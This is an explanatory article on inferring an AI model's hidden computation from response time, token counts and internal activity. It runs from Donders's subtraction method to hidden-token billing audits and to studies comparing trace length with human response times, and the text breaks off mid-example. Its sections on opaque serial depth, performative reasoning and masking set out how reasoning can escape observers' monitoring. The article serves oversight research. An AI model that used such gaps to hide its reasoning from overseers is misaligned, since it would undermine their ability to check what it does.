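# Inferring hidden computation in AI models from response time, token counts and internal activity

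## Donders's subtraction method and how a language model spends compute

Mental chronometry is the study of mental processes through the time they take. Its basic measure is reaction time, the interval between a stimulus and a person's response. Psychologists have used differences in reaction time since the 1860s, with interruptions, to infer mental steps they cannot observe directly.

A similar problem now arises with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of them write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the people who oversee them read that text to see how the model reached its answer. But a provider may hide some of the text, and the network also does a good deal of computation that it never puts into words. Unreported computation is work that shapes the output but doesn't appear in any text the observer can see. If this work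 takes time or uses another resource that an observer can measure, methods that psychologists developed for people might reveal it. Whether those methods work depends on how a model uses its time, which is rather different from how a person does.

### Donders's three tasks

In 1850, Hermann von Helmholtz timed a nerve impulse, which physiologists had doubted anyone could do. Johannes Müller, the leading physiologist of the day, had predicted that scientists would probably never have the means to do it. Helmholtz stimulated a frog's nerve at two points, one close to the muscle and one farther away, and timed the muscle's contraction in each case. The difference between the two times was how long the impulse took to travel between the points.

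Franciscus Donders, a physiologist at Utrecht, wanted to measure the speed of thought, as Helmholtz had measured the speed of nerve conduction. His *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The speed of mental processes", 1868) lists twelve steps between a stimulus and a response, starting in the sense organ and ending in the muscle. His rough estimates for nerve conduction left less than a tenth of a second for forming an idea of the stimulus and deciding to respond. This was only an upper limit, and the data didn't rule out that the mental part took no time at all.

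He got around this by adding a mental step to the task and measuring how much longer the response took. In the earliest version, reported in Amsterdam in 1865, the subject had electrodes on both feet. In some trials the subject knew which foot would get the shock and responded with the hand on that side. In others the subject did not know, and had to work out the side before moving the matching hand. Responses took 66 milliseconds (ms) longer when the subject did not know.

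This figure lumps together two things, recognizing the stimulus and choosing the response. To pull them apart Donders used spoken syllables. One person called a syllable into a phonautograph, a device that traces sound as a line on a turning cylinder, and the subject called one back as fast as possible. A tuning fork vibrating 261 times a second drew a line on the same cylinder and served as the clock. There were three tasks:

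- Simple reaction: the subject knows that "ki" is coming and answers "ki".
- Choice reaction: any of several syllables may come, and the subject repeats whichever it is.
- One stimulus only: any of several syllables may come, but the subject answers only "ki" and otherwise stays silent.

In the last task, the subject can hold the mouth ready for "ki" throughout, as in the simple reaction, so there is no response to choose. The task adds only the need to recognize the syllable.

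| Task | Mean time | Fastest response |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction | 201 ms | 170.5 ms |
| One stimulus only | 237 ms | 212.6 ms |
| Choice reaction | 284 ms | 237.5 ms |

Donders estimated from the mean response times that recognition took 36 ms, and that recognition and choice together took 83 ms. From the fastest responses, he got 42 and 67 ms. He thought the fastest responses were the purest, since any distraction lengthens a reaction, but he also knew that a tense subject sometimes responds too early, so he averaged the two sets of estimates. That gave 39 ms for recognition and 75 ms for recognition and choice together, leaving 36 ms for the choice. Modern accounts tend to subtract the means alone. In *Reaction time*, Santiago, Meseguer and Valenzuela (2025) do this and get 47 ms for selecting and preparing the response.

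These numbers come from only 38 responses, all given by Donders himself on a single August evening. He ran the three tasks in three series, and the estimates for recognition, one from each series, were 16, 42 and 45 ms when converted from his tuning-fork counts. Other people found the one-stimulus task hard and kept answering when they should have stayed silent. Donders threw out any series with even one such slip, because it suggested that the subject had not been waiting to recognize the syllable.

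The time needed for a two-way decision also varied with the task. Telling red light from white and answering with the correct hand added 154 ms on average for five people, while telling two vowel sounds apart and repeating the right one added only 56 ms for Donders himself. He attributed the difference to practice, since people are used to repeating sounds but not to moving a particular hand for a particular colour. The figures are therefore specific to the people and tasks he tested, and later researchers adopted his method more than his numbers.

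### The formula and its assumptions

The method comes down to one line:

T(with the step) − T(without the step) = duration of the step

*Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004), a textbook chapter, writes Donders's tasks as sums, which makes the cancelling easy to see:

- Simple reaction = perception + movement
- One stimulus only = perception + discrimination + movement
- Choice reaction = perception + discrimination + choice + movement

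Subtracting the top line from the middle one leaves only discrimination, and subtracting the middle line from the bottom one leaves only choice.

The psychologist Saul Sternberg (2001), in *Separate Modifiability, Mental Modules, and the Use of Pure and Composite Measures*, breaks the subtraction method into three hypotheses. The first, task analysis, is that the experimenter knows which processes each task contains, and that the longer task contains everything in the shorter one plus the step of interest. The second, pure insertion, is that adding the step leaves the duration of every other process unchanged. The third is that the durations add up to the total, as they do if the processes are stages that follow one another in time. If all three hold, the mean time on the shorter task estimates the duration of the shared part, and the difference between the means estimates the duration of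 the inserted step.

The method derives two estimates from two measurements, which leaves no data to check the hypotheses. Later psychologists doubted the assumption of pure insertion, and Sternberg's 1969 method avoids it by varying conditions within a single task. Researchers kept using subtraction and extended it from reaction times to brain scans, where they subtract the activity in one task from the activity in another. In *Donders is dead*, Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015) call the idea a central tenet of cognitive neuroscience, though they think the practice rests on a mistake about how brain activity behaves.

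### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and it may also include spaces and punctuation (imec, *What is your GPU*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms the numbers for each token separately. After the top layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one, and the software picks one.

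A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it predicts the next token. To write a longer text, the software appends the new token to the existing text and runs the model again. A 300-token answer therefore takes about 300 forward passes, which must run one after another.

The hardware can process all of the prompt's tokens together because they are available from the start. According to an article in ACM Queue, this step sets the time to the first token, after which the remaining tokens follow one at a time. To avoid recomputing everything at every pass, the model keeps certain intermediate results for each earlier token in a store called the KV cache. *All About Transformer Inference* describes how the model reads this cache for each new token and adds that token's results to it.

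A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. The model generates it with the same kind of forward pass, and at the same speed, as the answer, whether or not the user sees it.

### Why a hard token takes no longer than an easy one

People would answer a prompt ending "the capital of France is" at once, but would have to think about one ending "391 divided by 17 is". A standard model does the same amount of arithmetic for both if the prompts are equally long.

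The reason is visible in the formula for the cost of a forward pass. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the average number of operations per token, leaving aside some small parts of the network, as

C = 2L(4d² + 2d·f + n·d)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, f is the width of the feed-forward step, and n is the number of tokens in the whole text. The formula has no variable for difficulty. The term 4d² is the number of weights in the attention step, and 2d·f is the number in the feed-forward step. The 2 in front is there because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, as *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for computer code, explains in its derivation.

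Compute per token does depend on the length of the text, because the model looks back over the earlier tokens when it processes each new one. The effect is small for short texts. If d = 4,096 and f is four times as large, the first two terms come to 12d², and the average compute used for looking back does not reach that amount until the text is about 49,000 tokens long. The effect matters more in long reasoning traces. *Energy-Aware Routing to Large Reasoning Models* (2026) models both time and energy per token as increasing linearly with context length. Comparisons between easy and hard tokens should therefore hold context length constant.

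Some tokens need more compute than others. In *What Does a Token Cost?*, Du, Han and colleagues (2026) took correct answers by a model with 72 billion weights, which had used the same amount of compute on every token, and found the smallest model that would have written each token. On two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems, a model with half a billion weights matched 92 to 95 percent of the tokens. They then added up the compute needed by the smallest sufficient model at each token. In the three groups of models tested, the tenth of the tokens that needed the most compute made up 64 to 80 percent of the total.

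In this experiment, the small model always saw the large model's text up to the token being predicted. When it wrote whole answers alone, its accuracy was 54 percentage points below the large model's. So agreement on a token does not show that the small model could have reached that point by itself. But the experiment does show how much the computation required to predict a token can differ from the computation a model uses to predict it.

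A person facing a harder choice can simply take longer. A standard model has a fixed number of layers, and at the top of them it must produce a prediction, good or bad. When the layers do not suffice, the prediction gets worse, but it does not come later. The only way for such a model to spend more on a question is to write more tokens. Leaving aside network delays and waiting for free hardware, the response time is roughly

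T = time to process the prompt + number of tokens × time per token

If we apply Donders's subtraction to two prompts of equal length, the prompt terms cancel, and the difference is mainly a count of extra output tokens. That count is useful, but it doesn't measure how long a mental step takes.

In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) say that most large language models give every token a fixed amount of computation, but that some designs vary it. Some stop early when an intermediate prediction looks good enough, some choose which layers to use for each token, and some run a token through the same layers several times. In this last kind, the number of passes per token is much closer to a human reaction time than a fixed amount of computation is. Moosa and colleagues trained small models of this kind without labels showing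 which tokens were hard. In an artificial language, tokens that required more additions and multiplications still went through more passes, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.65.

An ordinary model can also run inside a system whose output speed varies. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once, so text that the small model predicts well comes out faster. In routing, the provider sends some requests to a cheaper model. Either method could make easy text come out faster, and an observer who measures only response time may not know that it is in use.

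### Four kinds of unreported computation

"Hidden reasoning" can mean several things that leave different traces. Suppose someone asks a model whether 391 is prime. It is not, since 391 is 17 times 23.

With withheld text, the model might write out a series of trial divisions in a reasoning trace, while the provider shows the user only the word "No". Each token in the trace took a forward pass and so added to the response time, and this case suits Donders's method best of the four.

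Or the model might answer "No" straight away, having done any reasoning inside a forward pass. The pass would have taken just as long for a trivial question, so there is no extra time to measure. The length of such reasoning is limited because each layer needs the output of the one below. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines opaque serial depth as, in effect, the longest chain of dependent operations a model can perform without passing through readable text. In a standard model, this depth is proportional to the number of layers (*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026).

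The limit on a model's opaque serial depth depends on whether people can interpret its intermediate steps. DiffusionGemma refines a whole block of text over repeated steps instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts an upper bound on its opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people cannot interpret the intermediate drafts, and at 1.1 times if they can.

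The model may also keep writing out trial divisions (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) after its internal state indicates with confidence that the number is not prime. These later divisions are performative reasoning, which is text that continues after the answer is settled. They still take time to generate, so an observer who relied on response time would overestimate how much reasoning the answer needed.

Finally, the model might begin its reply "391 is the product of two primes", with 17 and 23 already determined when it writes "product". This is planning of later text, in which part of the work in an early forward pass serves tokens that come several passes later. The stored intermediate results can carry that work forward. The plan adds no tokens, so it need not add any time. It may also concern something harmless, such as how a sentence will end, so finding a plan is not the same as finding concealed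 reasoning.

### Candidate measures

Researchers can measure four main quantities. Latency is the time between a request and the response, or between successive tokens. Token count is the number of tokens the model generates, including any in a hidden trace. *CODA* (2026), a paper on training models to adjust the length of their reasoning to the question, treats token count as a practical proxy for compute. Settling depth is the first layer at which a prediction read from the middle of the network comes close to the final one. Activation and energy measures record how the network's internal values change or how much electricity the hardware draws.

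## Estimating hidden reasoning tokens from response time

Since a withheld reasoning trace still takes time to generate, the length of the wait can give an estimate of the length of the trace. In symbols, the rough formula for response time is

T = a + b × n

where T is the response time, a is the time to process the prompt, b is the time per generated token, and n is the number of generated tokens, visible and hidden together. If v of them are visible, the number of hidden tokens is

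h = (T − a) / b − v

Suppose a response takes 9.4 seconds and contains 50 visible tokens, and we know from earlier measurements that a = 0.4 seconds and b = 20 ms per token. Generation then took 9.0 seconds, enough for 450 tokens, so 400 were hidden.

An error in a does little harm here, since a tenth of a second is worth only five tokens. An error in b matters much more:

| Time per token | Tokens generated | Hidden tokens |
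|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | about 562 | about 512 |
| 20 ms | 450 | 400 |
| 24 ms | 375 | 325 |

The range is lopsided because b is in the denominator. Detecting that something besides the visible answer took time is much easier than estimating how many tokens it involved. At 20 ms per token, the visible answer would have arrived after 1.4 seconds, and it could account for the whole wait only at 180 ms per token. However, eight seconds in a queue would produce the same delay as hidden tokens.

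Treating b as constant assumes that the model runs every token through the same layers. It also ignores the slow rise in time per token as the text gets longer, so for long traces b is an average. A count of 400 tokens may or may not reflect how much thinking the answer needed.

### Measuring a and b

An observer can isolate a by sending a long prompt and asking for almost no output, so that processing the prompt takes up most of the response time. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) uses such prompts. The observer can measure b by timing the visible tokens as they arrive, assuming the model generates hidden tokens at the same speed.

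If the answer arrives token by token, the time to the first visible token also helps. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, measures this separately from the time to the first token of any kind, and in reasoning models the two differ by tens of seconds. At 20 ms per token, a ten-second gap corresponds to 500 hidden tokens. The benchmark sends 50 requests per region to measure the time to the first token, and reports the slow tail of the distribution as well as the median.

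The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses the timing model in reverse, to estimate time from tokens. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, it estimates the time a model needs per task by dividing the model's answer and reasoning tokens by its output speed. The company used to estimate the wait for the first token of the answer in a similar way. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, it has timed that wait directly since November 2026.

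A slide at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair gave median response times for a workload of 500 output tokens: 4.7 seconds for GPT-4.1, which does not reason, and over 40 seconds for o4-mini with high reasoning. Subtracting one from the other, as in Donders's method, gives a difference of at least 35 seconds. This difference can't be converted into a number of reasoning tokens without measuring a and b for each model, because they may differ between the two.

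### How closely response time follows token count

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) tested whether someone who could not read a model's output could infer its length from the response time, and then use the length to infer something private, such as the language of a translation. They did not study hidden reasoning. They ran four open models on their own machine, one request at a time, and found correlations of 0.987 to 1.000 between generation time and token count. For GPT-4o, which they reached over the internet through OpenAI's API (the interface through which programs send requests), the correlation was 0.370, so a linear relationship with token count accounted for only about 14 percent (0.370 squared) of the variation in response time.

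Most of the variation seemed to come from the server. Network delay varied by roughly 30 percent after the researchers excluded outliers, whereas the time per token varied more than twofold. In the worked example, values of b between 14 and 28 ms would give estimates between 271 and 593 hidden tokens.

Zhang and colleagues therefore sent a calibration request every minute and used the median of five. This raised their success rate by 6 percentage points over simpler methods on one of the five test days, but it made little difference when the load was stable. They could tell with about 75 percent accuracy which of two classifications GPT-4o had given, compared with 50 percent for guessing, because the model tended to write a longer explanation for one than for the other. This result is compatible with the weak correlation because sorting responses into longer and shorter ones is much easier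 than counting the tokens in a single response.

When the researchers controlled the server, response time was nearly as good as the true token count for identifying the target language of a translation. They sent translation requests from Ohio to a machine in Oregon and subtracted the network's round-trip time. For one model, with 50 requests per guess, they identified the language with 83.2 percent precision from response times and 82.5 percent from actual token counts.

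Later studies often had other aims. *Whisper Leak* (2025), for example, classifies the topic of a prompt from the sizes and arrival times of data packets. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) estimates output length, but from timing effects in memory that several processors share. It reports rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.80 for outputs of 7 to 256 tokens. About a third of these outputs ended naturally, and the rest reached a preset limit.

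Some of the most useful data on hidden reasoning come from the operator of ChessBench, a site where language models play chess against each other. In July 2026, after receiving a large bill, the operator started a thread titled *Gpt-5.6* on OpenAI's developer forum about how the company counted tokens for its GPT-5.6 models. Each request asked for a single move, so the visible answer was about four tokens long and nearly everything else was hidden reasoning. OpenAI reported the number of reasoning tokens and the total number of output tokens for each response. The two should have been almost equal, but in the worst case OpenAI reported 21,064 reasoning tokens and 466,818 output tokens, and billed for the larger number.

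The operator had timed the calls independently. If the larger number had been right, the model would have generated about 2,000 tokens per second for 226 seconds. With the smaller number, the speed was 60 to 92 tokens per second in all 715 GPT-5.6 calls, and response time correlated with the number of reasoning tokens at 0.92.

A second user's test makes it unlikely that the very high rate came from generating several traces in parallel. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, generation stopped at exactly 16,384 reasoning tokens, yet the reported total was 273,250. The two users found that the inflated totals were consistent with the software adding the running count of reasoning tokens again after each section of the trace. OpenAI's staff escalated the report but did not confirm this diagnosis in the thread.

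The correlation of 0.92 is far higher than the 0.370 for GPT-4o. But the traces ranged from about a dozen tokens to over 20,000, and a wide range of lengths tends to raise a correlation. The fastest calls still ran about 1.5 times as fast as the slowest, the same ratio as between 16 and 24 ms in the worked example. Timing is therefore precise enough here to detect a ninefold overcount, but not one of 20 percent.

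### Auditing the provider's count

Most users never estimate the number of hidden tokens, because the provider reports it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a usage record for a response from OpenAI's o4-mini that used 2,950 output tokens, including 2,624 reasoning tokens. The user pays for all 2,950 but sees only the remaining 326 and, at most, a summary of the reasoning. The summary is often empty for the OpenAI models that *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examines.

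Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) found in *The Reasoning Tax* that reasoning tokens often account for most of the cost of running a model, so the count matters financially. According to *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025), an audit without access to the full trace should establish that the number of hidden tokens is within a reasonable range and that those tokens contribute to the answer.

One way to do this is for the provider to commit to a trace without revealing it. In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the auditor sees the prompt, the answer and the reported counts. The provider divides the trace into blocks and converts each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then combines cryptographic fingerprints of these embeddings, pair by pair, into a single code and gives the code to the auditor. Later, the auditor requests a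 small sample of the embeddings and checks that they match the code. The auditor also uses two small neural networks to assess whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer.

Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on public reasoning traces with fabricated tokens added. When fabricated tokens outnumbered real ones three to one, the audit detected up to 94.7 percent of cases on average. When 10 percent of the tokens were fabricated, it detected 40.1 percent. The two networks also wrongly flagged 12 and 17 percent of honest samples. After a failed check, the auditor tests another block, but an honest provider that fails the whole audit has to disclose its original text to clear itself. The scheme also requires the provider's active cooperation.

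Wang and colleagues propose an alternative, PALACE, which uses only the prompt and the answer during the audit. They train a language model on examples with known reasoning lengths to predict the number of hidden tokens in new cases. The auditor flags a response if the reported number is too far from the prediction. The table gives results for one version, tested on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs.

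| Type of question | Predictions within 33% of the true count | Average error for one response | Error for the total over all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 87% | 18% | 6% |
| Mathematics | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Programming | 60% | 35% | 6% |
| Medical | 59% | 34% | 14% |

Using the content of the text clearly improves the estimates. A simple network given only the lengths of the prompt and answer came within 33 percent of the true count for just 27 percent of the mathematics problems. The method's errors partly cancel over many responses, so it is better suited to checking a monthly bill than a single charge.

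For a single response, PALACE is about as accurate as the timing estimate in the worked example, which could be 19 percent too low or 28 percent too high. PALACE makes errors because problems with similar answers can need very different amounts of reasoning, while the timing estimate makes errors because server speed varies. Since the errors have different causes, using both methods should work better than using either alone. PALACE does not use response times, although Wang and colleagues suggest adding other information about each request.

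PALACE still depends on the provider for its training examples, as the commitment scheme does for its embeddings. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that audits that rely on the provider's evidence can miss large overcounts. They recommend tying the count to attested hardware, cryptographic proofs of the computation or re-execution by a third party. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a system of signed receipts that link every token charge to a particular call. The system adds 54 to 66 ms of processing per request, about as long as three tokens take in the worked example. Its guarantee is relative to the authenticated evidence, so it is strongest against charges that match no signed call.

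Miscounts can be honest mistakes, and they can favor the user. *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (The News International, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI admitted it had undercounted most users' consumption of their GPT-6.2 plan allowances during launch week. After the correction, users would reach their limits 40 percent faster on one model and 25 percent faster on the other. The error affected subscription limits, not API token counts, but it is another reason to have a measurement independent of the provider.

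A reported count of zero also doesn't prove that a model did no reasoning. A user of the AI service Groq complained, in *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics*, that the usage record always listed zero reasoning tokens even though the response included the reasoning text. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), several models that the author labelled as capable of reasoning returned no hidden tokens under ordinary settings, while a few others returned many thousands. A zero can mean either that the model wrote its steps in the visible answer or that it did not reason in text at all.

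### What else changes the response time

Averaging repeated measurements reduces noise, but it estimates the typical number of hidden tokens rather than the number in any one response, because a model may write a trace of a different length each time it receives the same prompt. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that recur on every run.

Network delay is the easiest disturbance to correct for. An observer can measure the round-trip time separately, subtract it, and take the median of repeated requests from the same place. When text arrives in bursts, however, the gaps between packets are not the gaps between tokens. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that the type of prompt affected response timing even for a fixed model, but its data could not separate the time to generate tokens from the effects of serving and packaging them. Server-side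 timestamps would separate the two.

Repeating a request can make the estimate worse when prompts are cached. If the server has recently processed the same opening text, it can reuse the stored results, so the second request may have a much smaller *a* than the first. In the worked example this could change the estimate by at most 20 tokens, but the effect may be large with a very long prompt. Provider records solve the problem when they include the number of cached tokens. In *Question with "Usage" in OpenAI compatibility*, a user on Google's developer forum posted a GPT-5 record in which 1,408 of 1,486 prompt tokens came from the cache, and asked why the Gemini record lacked that field.

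Shared batches affect b as well as a. A server usually processes requests from many customers together, and a request may have to wait for a place. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) points out that the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time depending on batching, cache reuse, whether the model is already loaded, and whether another model shares the processor. Artificial Analysis tests under load every six hours and averages the results over five days, which gives a good estimate of typical speed. Interpreting a single response requires the speed at that moment, so calibration requests sent at about the same time are more useful. They reduce the error but do not remove it, though a provider's log of waiting times and batch sizes could remove most of it.

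Speculative decoding, which uses a small drafting model, can also make hidden tokens faster or slower than visible ones. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that the number of drafted tokens the large model accepts at each step depends on the data, and *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that the acceptance rate depends on how predictable the text is. A hidden trace full of routine algebra might therefore be generated faster than the visible answer from which the observer estimated b. If the hidden tokens in the worked example took 15 ms each and the visible ones 20 ms, the 50 visible tokens would take one second, leaving eight seconds for about 533 hidden tokens instead of 400. This error is systematic, so repeating the same prompt would not reveal it. Varied prompts help in estimating an average speed, which is why Artificial Analysis uses them, but correcting the estimate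 for a hidden trace would require a record of the accepted drafts or of the number of forward passes.

If the provider routes some requests to another model, a and b may both change. Repeated measurements may then fall into two clusters, which suggests routing, but if the models' speeds overlap, the measurements may not show which model handled a given request. A reliable record of the model version would identify it. Artificial Analysis requires providers to confirm the version on request and forbids them from giving its tests separate hardware or smaller batches than other customers get. It also compares results from its main account with those from independent test accounts, because a provider that recognized the benchmark could make its ordinary service look faster than it is.

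Tool calls, such as web searches or code execution, add time during which the model may generate nothing. When the tool runs on the user's side, between requests, the user can time it and exclude that time, as Artificial Analysis does. When the provider runs it within the response, the user sees only a single long wait, and repeating the request usually repeats the tool call. Timestamped logs would remove this error. The provider's count of reasoning tokens can also miss deliberation that a model writes inside a tool call. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports a case where this happened and the count of native reasoning tokens was zero. The response time would still include the time spent generating those tokens.

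Rounded token counts affect any attempt to calibrate the timing model against provider records, though they don't affect the response time itself. The o4-mini record lists 2,624 reasoning tokens and the GPT-5 record lists 512. A third record, from *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, lists 192 for a request to say hello world. All three are multiples of 64, which would happen by chance about once in 262,000 times, so OpenAI was probably rounding its counts then. The later GPT-5.6 counts, such as 21,064, are not multiples of 64.

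Rounding token counts in steps of 64 can cause an error of up to 1.3 seconds at 20 ms per token, which is serious for a short trace but trivial for a long one. Repeating a request whose trace always has the same length would not reduce this error. Across responses of many different lengths, the rounding errors tend to average out to a constant, which shifts the estimate of a but leaves b nearly unaffected. An exact count from the provider would remove the error.

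### Deliberate masking

A provider may also change response times on purpose, for instance to protect its customers' privacy. *Mirage* (2026) proposes this for cached prompts. The server still uses the cache to save computation, but it delays the output until the timing looks like that of an uncached prompt. This works because an outside observer can measure only the delay, not the computation behind it.

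The same idea would work for reasoning traces. A provider could hold back every answer until a fixed time had passed, or release visible tokens at a steady rate unrelated to generation speed. Averaging over repeated requests can remove random delays if the observer knows their mean, but it can't recover differences that a fixed schedule has erased. To recover those, the observer would need server-side records from the provider that hid the timing.

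Thorough masking slows the service, since short responses have to take as long as the longest ones. Zhang and colleagues estimated that padding translations to hide the number of tokens would add an average performance overhead of 93 percent for one model, and around 13 percent for two others whose token counts differed less between languages. The overhead would presumably be much higher for reasoning models, whose traces can range from a dozen tokens to many thousands, so a provider might settle for hiding small differences.

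A provider can hide the true generation time by adding delay, but it cannot deliver a response before the model has finished it. An observer who knows the model's maximum speed can therefore use the response time to calculate the maximum number of hidden tokens, as long as the system does not generate several traces in parallel. The response time does not give a minimum, because the added delay could account for the whole wait.

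## Whether the number of reasoning tokens measures thinking

Even an exact count of a model's hidden tokens does not show whether the model needed them to answer the question. Psychologists treat a longer response time in people as a sign of a more demanding question, so one way to check token counts is to give people and models the same questions and compare the counts with people's response times.

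### Trace length and human response time

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a reasoning trace before they answer. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort spent on a problem (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

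An early version of the study covered four kinds of reasoning. The version published in PNAS in November 2025 covered seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning, and the ARC challenge. In ARC, the solver works out how one colored grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning traces are public.

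Within a task, the problems that took people longer also tended to get longer reasoning traces from models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the average correlation as 0.57, and *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) gives a range of 0.34 to 0.89 depending on the task. When de Varda and colleagues averaged all the problems in each task and compared the tasks, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and the ARC puzzles took the most of both.

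The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven points, one per task. The tasks range from short sums to grid puzzles, so almost any measure that rises with the amount of work would put them in roughly the right order. The 0.57 correlation comes from a harder test, which compares problems of the same kind. Within a typical task, trace length accounts for about a third (0.57 squared) of the variation in human response time.

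A correlation also ignores scale. If DeepSeek-R1 had written twice as many tokens on every problem, both correlations would have been the same. They therefore do not show how many seconds a token corresponds to, or how long any single step takes, which is what Donders wanted to measure. We also can't assume that tokens add up like durations. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that the reasoning effort on a combined question does not equal the sum for its parts.

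### The exchange in PNAS

PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. Hu and Wang summarize the exchange.

Dujmović objected that similar behavior does not imply a similar mechanism. A bird and a car both take longer to cover a greater distance, but one flaps its wings and the other burns fuel. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming only that people take longer and models generate more tokens when a problem demands more, not that the two use the same procedure. They considered this match an empirical phenomenon worth explaining. The reply seems right to me as a defense of the study, but it means that an observer cannot infer from response times or token counts alone which steps a person or model took, which is what an observer of hidden reasoning would most like to know.

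Vankov and colleagues argued that models may learn trace length as a habit in training, without adjusting it to the problem. They changed the reasoning effort setting of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found long traces for trivial questions such as 2 + 2. De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and varies with the main dimensions of problem complexity. They added that a model can have a minimum trace length for trivial questions and still write more for harder ones.

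The accuracy result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because reasoning models get nearly all of the arithmetic problems right and more reasoning could hardly improve their scores. But learned habits clearly affect length. Hu and Wang cite an experiment that trained student models to imitate the traces of models trained by reinforcement learning. The students kept the form of the long traces, but the average correlation between their trace lengths and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Someone who saw only one student's trace would have no obvious way to tell that its length had become a poorer guide to difficulty.

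The third letter, by Hu, suggested that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce what comes next without recording the computation behind it. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can follow the effort of human thinking even if the trace is not faithful. People's spoken accounts of their own reasoning are not a transparent record either.

A person's response time is a by-product of the work, but training can change how much a model writes without changing how much it needs to write. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), Palod and colleagues trained models from scratch to test whether trace length tracks problem difficulty, and they describe the correlation as brittle. Some of the text may also be performative reasoning, which Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports is common early in traces on easier tasks.

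### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang then tried to settle part of the argument by experiment. Hu is apparently also the author of the third letter. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven tasks, leaving out the grid puzzles. Within tasks, the correlation between trace length and human response time ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and each task's correlation hardly changed with the effort setting. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.89 at all three settings.

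But the effort setting hardly changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the ratio of high-effort to low-effort tokens was about 1.0, and on the other tasks the change was small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang write that finding the same correlation at every setting is uninformative if effort does not change trace length. By that standard, their arithmetic results provide little evidence about whether the correlation would hold under a real change in effort.

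They interpret the setting as an upper limit on tokens, so if a model needs 150 tokens for a sum, raising the limit from 1,000 to 5,000 makes no difference. On this account, the model learned in training how much to write for each kind of problem, and the setting does not change that. This interpretation is reasonable, but the tasks may have been too easy for the setting to matter. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) test the effort settings of the same two models on 698 exam questions and describe such settings as a way to shorten the reasoning.

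The statistical test also used only 12 pairs of correlations for each comparison. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as if it did, which Hu and Wang classify as inconclusive.

Their arithmetic comparisons are more useful. They checked whether the models wrote more tokens for subtraction than addition, for three numbers than two, for two-digit numbers than one-digit numbers, and for sums that require carrying (27 + 15) than sums that don't (21 + 14). The models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. These are 16 comparisons repeated at three settings that barely differed, so 47 out of 48 overstates the evidence, but the direction is still very consistent.

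Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problems were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. A habit of writing at length about everything would not produce this pattern, so the strongest version of the verbosity objection is probably wrong. But a model that writes out its working will use more tokens for a sum with more steps, whether or not it needed to write them out.

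### Stories, offensive posts and made-up words

A model might learn to recognize difficult forms of logic problem and write more in response, without searching for the answer. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to avoid this by using abduction, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance.

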